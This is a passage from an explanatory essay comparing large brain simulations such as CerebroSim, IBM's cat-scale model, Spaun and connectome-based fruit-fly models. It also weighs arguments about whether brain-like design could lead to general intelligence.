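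The program can keep a new strength only by storing it. If learning changes most of the network's synapses, the program has to store a number for each of them, and the memory saving disappears. For 100 trillion synapses at four bytes each, the strengths alone would fill 400 terabytes. LineShine has more than twenty times that much memory, so it has room for them, but CerebroSim cannot learn because it has no learning rule. The program, the scan data and the seed determine all of the model's wiring. They existed before the first spike, so the wiring cannot record the model's own experience.

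Such a network could still be useful. Animals are born with working circuits, although their genes are far too few to list every synapse, so a compact set of rules can generate a capable network. But those rules have to be found. In animals, they evolved through selection over a very long time. Feng and colleagues chose theirs to fit scans and known properties of neurons, and did not select them for performance on any task.

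IBM's older and smaller simulation was better equipped in this respect. Its synapses could change with activity, and the model filled the computer's 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes per synapse. Randal Koene, a brain emulation researcher quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bad Emulation Advance*, thought this storage set it apart from earlier "storageless" simulations. But the storage doesn't show that the model had formed any memories. IBM's film of the model showed activity spreading from a stimulus shaped like the company's logo, and Modha (2009), who led the project, warned viewers that the model was not learning the logo.

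### Comparing the records

CerebroSim is not the largest simulation by number of neurons or synapses. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues) describes a later IBM run with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, which used the design of IBM's brain-inspired TrueNorth chip. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses for the 2009 simulation, which Modha's announcement gave as 1 billion and 10 trillion. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2013) reported a run similar in size to the 2009 simulation, led by the physicist Markus Diesmann, on its K computer.

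Feng and colleagues also list two recent rivals. One is a model of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, with 9 million detailed neurons. The other is the Digital Brain, which has 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses. Their own work, which involved Diesmann and others at Germany's Jülich Research Centre, prepares for the European supercomputer JUPITER.

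| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Neurons and wiring | Did it run at this size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 5,500 | Simple neurons, wiring from statistics on cat cortex, learning synapses | Yes |
| IBM, TrueNorth design | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | Simulated chip cores | Yes |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | Random wiring | Yes |
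| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | No record of individual synapses | Yes |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Detailed neurons, wiring based on mouse data | Yes |
| Jülich and partners, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 11,250 | Simple neurons, random wiring | Yes |
| The same model on JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 | The same | No, this is an extrapolation |
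| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | Simple neurons, random wiring within limits set by scans, fixed synapses | Yes |

The simulations rank differently in each column. IBM's TrueNorth run has by far the most neurons and the fewest synapses per neuron. The Fugaku model has the fewest neurons, but it needed 145,728 nodes, or one for every 62 neurons. CerebroSim fitted 4.7 million neurons onto each node. LineShine's nodes are more powerful, but much of the gap must come from the level of detail, since Fugaku's neurons follow the biology of real cells far more closely. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that the Fugaku model's wiring and cell types came from the Allen Institute, an American research centre that maps mouse brains. The model covers 86 regions of the cortex, not the whole brain as the headline suggests. Anton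 Arkhipov, who worked on it, called it a technical milestone that gave the team confidence in building larger models.

Even "human-scale" has no fixed meaning. Feng and colleagues assume the human brain has 100 trillion synapses, but Golosio and colleagues describe 35 trillion as about 10% of the connections in the human cortex, which implies about 350 trillion in the cortex alone. By that estimate, CerebroSim has less than a third as many synapses as the cortex, though it models the entire brain. RIKEN described its 2013 network as 1% of the brain's network, but if the brain has 100 trillion synapses, RIKEN's network had 10% as many.

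The figure for JUPITER needs the most care. Golosio and colleagues ran their model on up to 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, which was the most its operators allowed. To estimate the memory and building time that larger networks would need, they had four GPUs each build their own share of such a network without building the rest. These parts never exchanged spikes. They then extrapolated to JUPITER and concluded that it could hold 20 billion neurons, 87 times as many as they had simulated.

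News reports overstated the paper's claim. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that the team had demonstrated a network on JUPITER matching the cortex's 20 billion neurons. The paper supports only the claim that JUPITER should be able to hold a network of that size. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published report of a full-size run.

### Speed

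Sources differ on the speed of IBM's 2009 simulation. A report quoted in Overcoming Bias said it took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of brain activity, which is 100 times slower than real time. Modha's page gives the slowdown as 100 to 1,000 times in one place and 83 times in another. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues give it as 643 times for each hertz of average firing rate, so a second of activity takes 643 seconds if neurons fire once per second on average, and longer if they fire more often. Berkeley Lab (2009), IBM's partner in the work, called the simulation "near real-time".

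The length of the time step also matters. IBM's 2007 rat-scale model ran only 10 times slower than real time, but it updated its neurons every millisecond, while the cat-scale model updated them ten times as often.

Smaller models are not always much faster, because detail also takes time to compute. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) cites a model of one human hemisphere that needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate 10 seconds of activity. That is about 16 minutes if all the cores work at once. The paper also cites a highly detailed model of part of a rat's cortex that takes six days to simulate ten minutes of activity.

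| Simulation | Activity produced | Computing time | Times slower than life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex, 4 million neurons (Golosio and colleagues) | – | – | 15 |
| One human hemisphere | 10 seconds | about 16 minutes | about 94 |
| IBM, 2009 | 5 seconds | 500 seconds | 100 |
| Part of a rat's cortex, in detail | 10 minutes | about 6 days | about 860 |
| IBM, TrueNorth design | – | – | 1,542 |
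| K computer, 2013 | 1 second | 40 minutes | 2,400 |

These rates would matter a lot if anyone wanted to raise a brain model like an animal. At IBM's rate, simulating a kitten's first year would take a century. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but nobody can use this method today to give a network years of experience to learn from.

Modha predicted in 2009 that a human-scale simulation in nearly real time might become possible in 2019, on a computer capable of a billion billion operations a second. CerebroSim ran on a machine of that class and reached human scale seven years after that date. It lacked the learning synapses of IBM's model, and nobody outside the team can calculate how fast it ran.

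### Does size matter in itself?

Diesmann, who leads the plan to use JUPITER, has given the main argument for building such large models. "We know now that large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones," he told *New Scientist*, as reprinted by Tangermann. A good reason to expect this is that many of a neuron's inputs come from distant parts of the brain, and a model of a small patch has to replace them with invented ones. Helmholtz's *Faster than the Biological Model* (2022) describes a widely used test network of 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, about a millionth of a human brain. The network produces realistic activity, but Helmholtz considers it far too small for reliable statements about the brain.

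Animals provide some evidence too. Richard Granger, a brain researcher at Dartmouth College, told IEEE Spectrum for *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) that big-brained mammals have abilities far beyond those of small-brained ones, and that the gains from greater size do not seem to diminish severely.

Granger's comparison holds a lot constant, however. A big-brained mammal also has wiring that evolution has tested, a body to control and years in which to learn. The K computer run increased the number of neurons but connected them at random, and RIKEN did not expect it to reveal anything new about the brain. Diesmann's claim is also weaker than it may sound, because a large network could do something qualitatively different, such as produce a rhythm that small networks cannot, and still be unable to solve a problem. None of this evidence shows that size is enough to produce an ability, though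 it may well be necessary for some.

Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex made the same distinction when he told *New Scientist* that researchers may be able to make simulations the size of a brain, but can't make simulations of the brain.

A fierce argument over this distinction followed IBM's announcement. Henry Markram led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, which was building a far more detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex. He wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the cat-scale result a scam, and sent copies to reporters. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) summarised his view that the model did not reach the level of an ant's brain. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) reproduces his technical complaint that IBM had used "point neurons", which have no branches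 and no detailed ion channels, the molecular gates that produce a cell's electrical signals.

Markram was right about the neurons, but the charge of fraud does not fit what Modha had said. Before the announcement, Modha stated that the model was not as powerful as a cat's brain in function, and IEEE Spectrum reports that he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain instead of a cat-scale simulation. On his own page, he writes that neuroscience has no recipe yet for wiring up a thinking system. The work also won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. One of its achievements was spreading the load over 147,456 processors with a variation of only 0.3%. Some of the praise did go too far. Overcoming Bias quotes an expert who called each neuron a faithful reproduction of what science knows about neurons.

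In Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski found the same shortcomings in both projects, though he placed them at opposite extremes of simplicity and realism. Neither model had senses or muscles, both lacked essential parts of the brain below the cortex, and their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour. Markram's complaint suggests that more detail would have closed the gap, but the more realistic model had these shortcomings too. Sejnowski suggested comparing the two models directly to see how much brain function the simpler neurons lose.

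The science writer John Horgan also criticized Markram, who had said that a human brain could be built in ten years. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, Horgan compared both simulations to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks, which have all the right parts but can't think. He argued that nobody knows how brains encode information, so nobody knows which details a simulation must include. If he is right, adding detail is as uncertain a way to produce intelligence as adding neurons.

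Sebastian Seung, another neuroscientist, thought the wiring was the larger problem. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from his book, he credited Markram with realistic neurons but pointed out that Blue Brain connected them at random, assuming that a synapse forms with some fixed probability wherever two neurons touch. Researchers had already found exceptions to that rule. A faithful simulation needs both accurate wiring and good neuron models, and when Seung wrote, biologists had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* but lacked good models of its neurons.

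He also objected that these projects had no well-defined criterion of success. Anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain. Testing whether people can tell the simulation from the original would show whether a finished simulation had succeeded, but it can't measure progress, because every earlier one fails. This objection applies as much to CerebroSim as to the 2009 models. Its two plots differ roughly as the team expected, but without an agreed measure, no one can say how close either is to a real brain.

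Bossard and colleagues argue that whether a model is adequate depends on what it is supposed to explain. A simple model that gets the average activity of a region right may serve a study of anaesthesia better than a detailed one that gets it wrong. Someone looking for seed AI wants to explain or predict ability. Ability is easier to test than resemblance to a brain, because a model can succeed or fail at a task whatever its neurons are like. Spaun performs several tasks with a tiny fraction of CerebroSim's neurons, while Feng and colleagues report no tasks performed by CerebroSim.

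## Checking what a brain model can do

A demonstration of ability can mislead as badly as a neuron count, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A simulated fly might extend its mouthparts towards sugar because a programmer wrote in that response, because the model copies the wiring that produces it in a real fly, or because the model learned the response after it led to food.

| Origin of the behaviour | Who or what supplied it | How to check | Where it is likely to stop |
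|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed | The builders chose a function and set the connections to compute it | Set a task that they did not prepare | At whatever they did not foresee |
| Inherited | Evolution shaped the wiring, and the builders copied it | Scramble the copied wiring and see whether the behaviour disappears | At what the animal can do, or earlier if the copy is poor |
| Learned | The model's own experience changed it | Compare it before and after the experience, or switch learning off | At the limits of its learning rule and its training |

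Most models mix these origins, so it is best to check where each ability came from. An ability's origin does not show how general the model is. A network that has learned only to read digits is as narrow as a program written to read them.

### How Spaun performs a task

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) describes Spaun, which was built to connect brain activity with behaviour, something earlier large simulations had not done. Spaun receives 28-by-28-pixel images through one fixed eye and draws its answers with a simulated arm. Its 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons form groups that represent about 20 of the brain's roughly 1,000 areas, according to Eliasmith's essay *Building a Behaving Brain*.

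Each task starts with a code. After "A3", for example, Spaun has to memorise the digits that follow and draw them when it sees a question mark. Its visual system reduces each image to a vector, a list of 50 numbers. A second stage converts this into a vector for a concept, such as TWO. Working memory combines the concept with another vector for its position in the list, then adds the result to what it already holds. When the question mark appears, neurons modelled on the basal ganglia, which help the brain select actions, redirect the flow of information. The network then recovers the digits one position at a time and turns them into arm movements.

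Spaun's neurons therefore have to represent vectors and perform calculations on them. The designers' method, the Neural Engineering Framework, has four steps, which the supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain* sets out:

1. Encoding. Each neuron has a preferred direction e, for which it fires most strongly, along with a gain α and a background current J. For a vector x, its activity is a = G[αe·x + J], where G is the neuron's response to input current. In Spaun, the program picks the preferred directions at random.
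2. Decoding. Each neuron also has a decoder d, which says how much its activity counts towards an estimate of x. The estimate is the sum of a × d over all the neurons in the group.
3. Choosing a function. The designers decide what the next group should receive, f(x). A computer then finds the decoders that minimise the squared difference between f(x) and the estimate, over the whole range of x.
4. Setting the connections. The strength of the synapse from neuron i in the first group to neuron j in the second is α_j × d_i·e_j, the product of the receiving neuron's gain, the sending neuron's decoder and the receiving neuron's preferred direction.

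Suppose x is a single number between −1 and 1, and the designers want the second group to receive its square. The first group has two idealised neurons. One fires at 100x spikes a second when x is positive, and the other does the same when x is negative, ignoring the sign. The best decoder for both is 0.0075. If x is 0.8, the first neuron fires 80 times a second, and the estimate is 80 × 0.0075 = 0.60, when the correct answer is 0.64. Another pair of neurons, which start to fire only when x is beyond 0.5 or −0.5, improves the fit:

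| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value of x² | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Estimate from two neurons | 0 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Estimate from four neurons | 0 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

If two neurons each have a decoder of 0.0075 for x², their synapses onto a neuron with a gain of 2 and a preferred direction of 1 have a strength of 2 × 0.0075 × 1 = 0.015. If the receiving neuron's preferred direction is −1, the strength is −0.015, and the synapses are inhibitory. To pass on x instead of x², the computer would keep the same neurons but solve for decoders of 0.01 and −0.01, which would change the connection strengths.

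In this example, the designers specified the function and used a computer to calculate the connections, so the network learned nothing from experience. They could have trained it with a spike-based learning rule instead, but calculating the connections takes several orders of magnitude less computing.

The same method lies behind Spaun's most impressive task, which resembles a question from an intelligence test. Spaun sees the rows 4, 3, 2 and 8, 7, 6, then an incomplete row, 4, 3, and has to supply the missing 2. In a simplified picture, each digit n is a compass direction of 30n degrees, so counting up by one means turning 30 degrees. The network finds a turn of −30 degrees between neighbours in the first two rows and stores the average turn. It then applies that turn to 3, at 90 degrees, and reaches 60 degrees, the direction for 2. Spaun itself uses long vectors instead of angles, and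 an operation called circular convolution instead of turning.

Spaun infers the rule from the examples, since nobody tells it that this row counts down. But its designers coded the digits so that the same operation always turns each digit into the next. Spaun can find rules about numerical order or the number of objects because the codes make those rules easy to express.

### Spaun's scores

| Task | Spaun | People |
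|---|---|---|
| Copy a handwritten digit | Reproduces the style of the writing | No comparison |
| Recognise a digit | 94% correct on unfamiliar examples | About 98% |
| Find the best of three options | Changes its choice when the odds change | No comparison, but the choices resemble those of rats |
| Recall a list | Errors are commonest in the middle | The same pattern; 17 of 22 averages fall within the model's range |
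| Count silently | 419 milliseconds per number | 344 milliseconds, give or take 135 |
| Answer questions about a list | Errors are commonest in the middle | No data for this task |
| Complete a pattern of symbols | Responds after 0.15 seconds of simulated time | Within 2 seconds |
| Complete a number pattern | 75%, adjusted to 88% | 89% |

The last row needs explaining because people taking the original test choose from eight answers, while Spaun has to produce its own. To compare them, Eliasmith and colleagues assumed that whenever Spaun was wrong, it could have narrowed the eight choices to two and then guessed, which gives 75% + 25% × 50%, or about 88%. If it had guessed among all eight, the figure would be 78%. The raw score of 75% also comes from only 40 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 88%. The human figure covers just 5 of the test's 36 problems, the ones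 that need only this kind of inference. Eliasmith writes in his essay that Spaun performs about as well as a person of average intelligence, which is fair for those five problems at most.

The comparison for recognising digits is loose too, since the human figure comes from a study of a different collection of handwriting. The results for memory and timing are better evidence, because Spaun makes mistakes where people make them and the team did not tune it separately for each task. These results support Spaun as a theory of how brains remember lists, but they don't show that it could do anything else.

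Spaun's main achievement is performing all eight tasks, in any order, with one set of circuits. Several of them share the same visual system and memory. Adding the number-pattern task needed only 900 more neurons because it could reuse the rest of the network, while another working memory would have needed about 200,000. Few AI systems in 2012 combined so many different tasks, so Spaun offers some evidence of flexibility.

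### What Spaun can and cannot learn

Spaun learns in two ways while it runs. In the task with three options, rewards change the strengths of some of its synapses. One option is rewarded 72% of the time and each of the others 12%, and the best option changes every 20 trials. Over 60 trials, Spaun shifts its choices to match, without getting worse at the other seven tasks. In the two pattern tasks, it learns a rule and holds it in the activity of its neurons, without changing any synapses.

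Some learning also took place before the model ran, when the team trained the visual system on natural images and handwritten digits. Only the final stage of that system consists of spiking neurons. The program calculates the earlier stages directly, because simulating another 250,000 neurons would have been too much for the available computers.

Spaun cannot learn a completely new task. It recognises and reasons about little except the digits from 0 to 9, and it cannot move its eye or shift its attention. The team thought that the same design methods would overcome many of these limits with more computing power. People would still have to specify each new ability, and Spaun explains little about how a brain develops its abilities.

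Training the model would also be very slow. One simulated second takes about 2.5 hours to compute, which is 9,000 times slower than real time. At that speed, an hour of simulated practice would take just over a year.

Xuan Choo, a member of the original team, later rebuilt the model as Spaun 2.0, with more than six million neurons. It performs 12 tasks, handles colour photographs, adjusts its arm to unfamiliar forces and follows simple instructions given while it runs. Following instructions brings it closer to taking on a new task without new wiring, but it can only follow those that use operations its designers have already built. Both versions fail the test of general competence, though they come closer to passing than a simulation that performs no tasks.

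### Is a programmed brain model just a slow computer?

In 2012 a LessWrong reader shared a news story about Spaun under the heading *New WBE implementation*, where WBE stands for whole brain emulation. One commenter replied that Spaun was neither an emulation nor AGI, arguing that its makers had written algorithms for particular tasks and then chosen synapse strengths to carry them out. Another commenter described the simulated brain as "a very slow programmable computer", but later withdrew the comment.

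The commenter was right that Spaun is not an emulation, since nobody scanned a brain to make it. Spaun is also not AGI, because its algorithms cover a few tasks with digits and do not include a general way to learn others. The fact that it was programmed is not enough to show this, since people who hope to build AGI from scratch intend to program at least its learning methods.

Terry Stewart, one of Spaun's designers, took questions in a second thread, *AmA by computational neuroscientists*. He called the method a "neural compiler" because it turns a mathematical description of a function into connections between neurons. When a commenter pointed out that a desktop computer also switches between tasks, Stewart replied that in other neural models a program outside the network usually does the switching, while Spaun does it with neurons arranged like the corresponding brain circuits. He accepted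 the more modest description that Spaun shifts between tasks on simulated neurons structured like the brain's, and he agreed that it cannot learn new tasks.

He also said the neurons shouldn't be dismissed as a slow way of running ordinary software, because they make some calculations easy and others hard. Combining two vectors of 500 numbers was simple, but finding the largest of five numbers was very difficult. This led the team to different algorithms for reasoning, which may tell neuroscientists something about the brain. These algorithms matter less for seed AI, because an algorithm suited to neurons can be just as narrow as any other.

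### A fly's reflexes from a wiring map

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons from the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. They neither trained the network nor wrote an algorithm for feeding.

The model sets the strength of a connection by multiplying the number of synapses between two neurons by 0.275 millivolts. It makes the result negative if the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter is inhibitory. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so its voltage must rise by 7 millivolts before it fires. By the model's equations, one spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by at most 4.3 millivolts, so the neuron doesn't fire. A second spike 5 milliseconds later takes it past the threshold.

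The 0.275 was the only number the team adjusted. They chose it so that strong activity in the neurons that taste sugar would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. They took everything else from the map, from earlier measurements and models, or from the neurotransmitter predictions.

To check that the wiring mattered, they shuffled the connection strengths at random. Tasting sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths. This is strong evidence that the model's response came from the fly's wiring.

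The team then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch neurons on or off. The largest comparison covered 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. So it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types had no effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87% of them.

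The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check, or 84% when the 106 types are excluded. It predicted that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this, although scientists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. The model also identified the main neurons in a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

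These scores mostly measure which neurons take part in a response, or whether a response occurs. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* covered a later project that used the model. It said that the virtual neurons' firing matched a real brain's with 95% accuracy, and attributed the figure to the company involved. The 2024 paper contains no such result. The figure may have come from the test of 106 types.

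The model's errors also show that a map of the connections is not enough to determine what a brain does. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect, although in a real brain it may. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can act over longer distances, and it wrongly predicted the role of a neuron that seems to depend on them. It can even be uncertain whether a connection excites or inhibits, because glutamate can do either in a fly's brain. The team assumed that glutamate always inhibits, and when they reversed the assumption, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

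The model's synapse strengths never change, so it does not learn. The tests covered feeding and grooming, and the model had no body or world to act in. The results show that a copied circuit can keep some of its functions, which is important for whole brain emulation, but these two sets of reflexes are very far from general competence.

### What moves Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video in which this brain model appeared to control a virtual fly's body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work as an integration of existing brain and body models. That description is much more cautious than the reaction of many viewers, who took the video as evidence that someone had uploaded a fly.

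The system works in steps of 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates the resulting neural activity. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. It converts this activity into commands such as "go faster" or "turn". Separate controllers turn the commands into movements of the body's 87 joints, and the new position changes what the fly senses next.

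| What the fly does | What the brain model contributes | What the builders added |
|---|---|---|
| Walks | Activity in a neuron linked to forward speed | The walking movements, from a controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Turns | Activity in two types of steering neuron | A hand-chosen rule for how sharply to turn, and the leg movements |
| Cleans its antennae | A path from touch-sensitive neurons to a grooming signal | The virtual dust and the controller for the movement |
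| Eats | A path from taste neurons to MN9 | The rule that converts taste into neural activity, and the movement |
| Sees | Very little that affects behaviour | A separate model of the visual system |

The connectome therefore helps determine when the fly feeds, grooms or turns, while the added controllers determine how it moves its legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon uses a handful. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but because the controllers produce the leg movements, a graceful walk is no evidence for the brain model.

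The walking controller learned from recordings of flies before the demonstration, but nothing in the brain model changed. Eon acknowledges that learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing. It calls the visual signals "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint showed that a lifelike walk can prove little about the brain model behind it. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) attached a model of the nervous system of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a fly's body. The team trained an adjustable network between the worm's neurons and the fly's joints by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* presented the result as a warning about using deep learning to fill gaps in biological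 models.

The two systems differ in that Eon chose the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them, so its brain model may have more influence over what the fly does. Repeating the shuffling test with the body attached would show whether it does. If a fly with scrambled connections still found the food, the added parts would be producing the behaviour. Eon's account does not describe such a test. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed criteria of success in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, much as Seung had done for the earlier brain simulations.

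News reports also differed on the size of the model. Gizmodo gave 125,000 neurons, a rounded figure from the 2024 paper's summary. Eon gives about 140,000, the size of the fuller published map of the same brain. The model Shiu and colleagues tested had 127,400. These differences don't affect the verdict on competence, because Eon's fly has only a few behaviours, most of which others had already modelled.

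### A map that includes the nerve cord

Part of the problem with Eon's fly is that its connectome stops at the neck. The circuits that move an insect's legs and wings are in its nerve cord, which is similar to a spinal cord. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, an analysis of a brain-and-cord map published in June 2026 found that local circuits near the body parts involved often control behaviour, without a single command centre in the brain. A model of the brain alone lacks these circuits, so its builders have to invent a replacement.

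In September 2026 an international team published a similar map of a male fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, a preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), counts 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, which the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) rounds to 166,700. Software traced the neurons in electron microscope images, and people then spent 44 person-years checking its work.

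Figures for the number of connections vary more. Berg and colleagues detected 312 million receiving sites, but they could assign both the sending and the receiving side to a checked neuron for only 40.1% of them. That leaves 125 million connections, the figure *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives for the whole map. Many of the missing connections involve fine branches that the team could not trace back to a neuron.

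With a map like this, builders could replace some of Eon's added controllers with the fly's own circuits, so more of the movement would come from the fly's wiring. They would still have to supply the strength of each synapse, the effects of chemical messengers and the properties of the muscles. They would also need a learning rule, because the map records one fly's connections at one moment and cannot show how experience would have changed them. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of an electric fish that combined a connectome with other data to model learning in part of the hindbrain. Fly modellers would need to do something similar for the whole nervous system.

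If they succeeded, the model might navigate, court a mate and learn which smells lead to food, as real flies do. It would then have a wider range of behaviour than Spaun and, unlike Spaun, could learn from experience in situations nobody had prepared. It would still fail the test of general competence, because a real fly fails it.

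## Whether brain-like design leads to general intelligence

People pass the test of general competence that flies fail, so a system modelled on the human brain might pass it too. That depends on whether its builders copy the features of the brain that make people intelligent.

### The brain as an existence proof

The simplest argument for brain-like design has three premises: people are generally intelligent, their intelligence comes from physical activity in their brains, and a computer can reproduce the parts of that activity that matter. If all three are true, simulated neurons can produce general intelligence.

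The third premise is the weakest because nobody knows which parts of the brain matter. Whole brain emulation is meant to avoid this problem by copying everything, but the argument doesn't show what a less complete copy can safely omit. It therefore offers little support to a simulation like CerebroSim, which matches the human brain's number of neurons but not its wiring. A real brain with its synapses rearranged at random would still have 86 billion neurons, but nobody would expect it to think.

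The brain is the only natural example of general intelligence, but artificial networks now show that large numbers of simple connected units can do a wide range of intellectual work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces these networks back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described networks of "all-or-none" neurons that could perform simple calculations. Today's networks hold conversations, make pictures and solve scientific problems. Their success makes it more plausible that neuron-like parts are enough for general intelligence. It also makes the brain less necessary as a model, since most of these networks copy very little of its structure and don't spike.

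### One learning method for the whole cortex

A bolder argument holds that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a single general learning method. If so, engineers could copy that method and let the system learn the rest from experience. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) contrasts this view with "evolved modularity", the theory that the mind is a collection of specialised, evolved programs. Cannell argues that people are born with machinery for learning and reward, a rough brain layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that they learn everything else.

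The most striking evidence is an experiment published in 2000, in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people learn to find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which brain scans show they process largely in the part of the cortex that normally handles vision.

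Cannell also argues from the size of the genome that learning must supply the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits of information, and he puts the number of synapses at about 100 trillion. That leaves one bit for every 17,000 synapses, even if the genome did nothing but specify them. But a genome can also encode compact rules that generate connections, as it does in animals that walk within hours of birth, so its size doesn't show that learning must supply them.

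A critic in the comments below the essay raised this point about newborn animals. The critic also noted that specialised regions appear in much the same places in different people, and that damage to one region can remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. The critic suspected that general learning was an inefficient fallback used when specialised modules fail. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys the software stored there, so such injuries fit both theories. The common layout also fits both if genes determine which senses connect to which regions. The newborn animals are harder to explain, unless the library of innate circuits is larger than Cannell supposes.

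The ferret experiment shows that one sensory area can take over another's function. It provides less evidence about planning or language, which may need more than finding patterns in a stream of signals.

The weakest premise is that the method is universal. Cannell means that it could learn anything computable with enough resources, but such a system could still learn nothing useful in a lifetime. He accepts that practical learners need good starting assumptions. In 2015 he took the success of deep learning, which trains artificial networks with many layers, as strong evidence that such learners need only a few of these assumptions. Later developments have largely supported him, because today's language models acquire their abilities from huge amounts of data through a few general training methods.

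Cannell also concluded that if the brain were a pure universal learner, successful AGI would very probably have a design much like the brain's. This does not follow, because there may be many good general learners with different designs. Deep learning relies on backpropagation, a way of calculating how to adjust every connection in a network, and Cannell acknowledged that there was little consensus on how the brain does anything equivalent.

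He also claims that a universal learning machine engages in "continuous recursive self-improvement". In his account of the brain, however, the learning machinery is part of the hardware, and the improvement is in the programs it learns. This is closer to Yudkowsky's weak self-improvement than to the strong kind.

### Copying the method without understanding the brain

Even if the cortex has a general learning method, neuroscientists may be a long way from finding it. They have a complete wiring diagram of the thirty or so neurons that control a crustacean's stomach, but after decades of work they still can't fully explain how the circuit operates, and a human brain has billions of times as many neurons.

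Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, accepts all this but thinks it matters much less than it seems. He expects some of the brain's mechanisms to remain impossible to understand in practice, because evolution exploits any physical effect that helps. He compares them to a circuit of 37 logic gates that the researcher Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution in 1996. The circuit relied partly on stray electrical effects between components, and it ran differently on supposedly identical chips.

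But the crustacean's circuit only has to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes argues that the same holds for the cortex. Its job is to find patterns, build a predictive model, and use the model to choose rewarding actions. If a mechanism helps with that job, there should be an understandable reason why, and someone who knows the reason can write a program with the same effect.

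He therefore predicts that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to work out than the complete design of a worm with 100 neurons. We know what human intelligence can do, such as hold conversations and invent technology. The worm's design includes every quirk that ever helped its ancestors survive, and a biologist may be unable to tell these from accidents.

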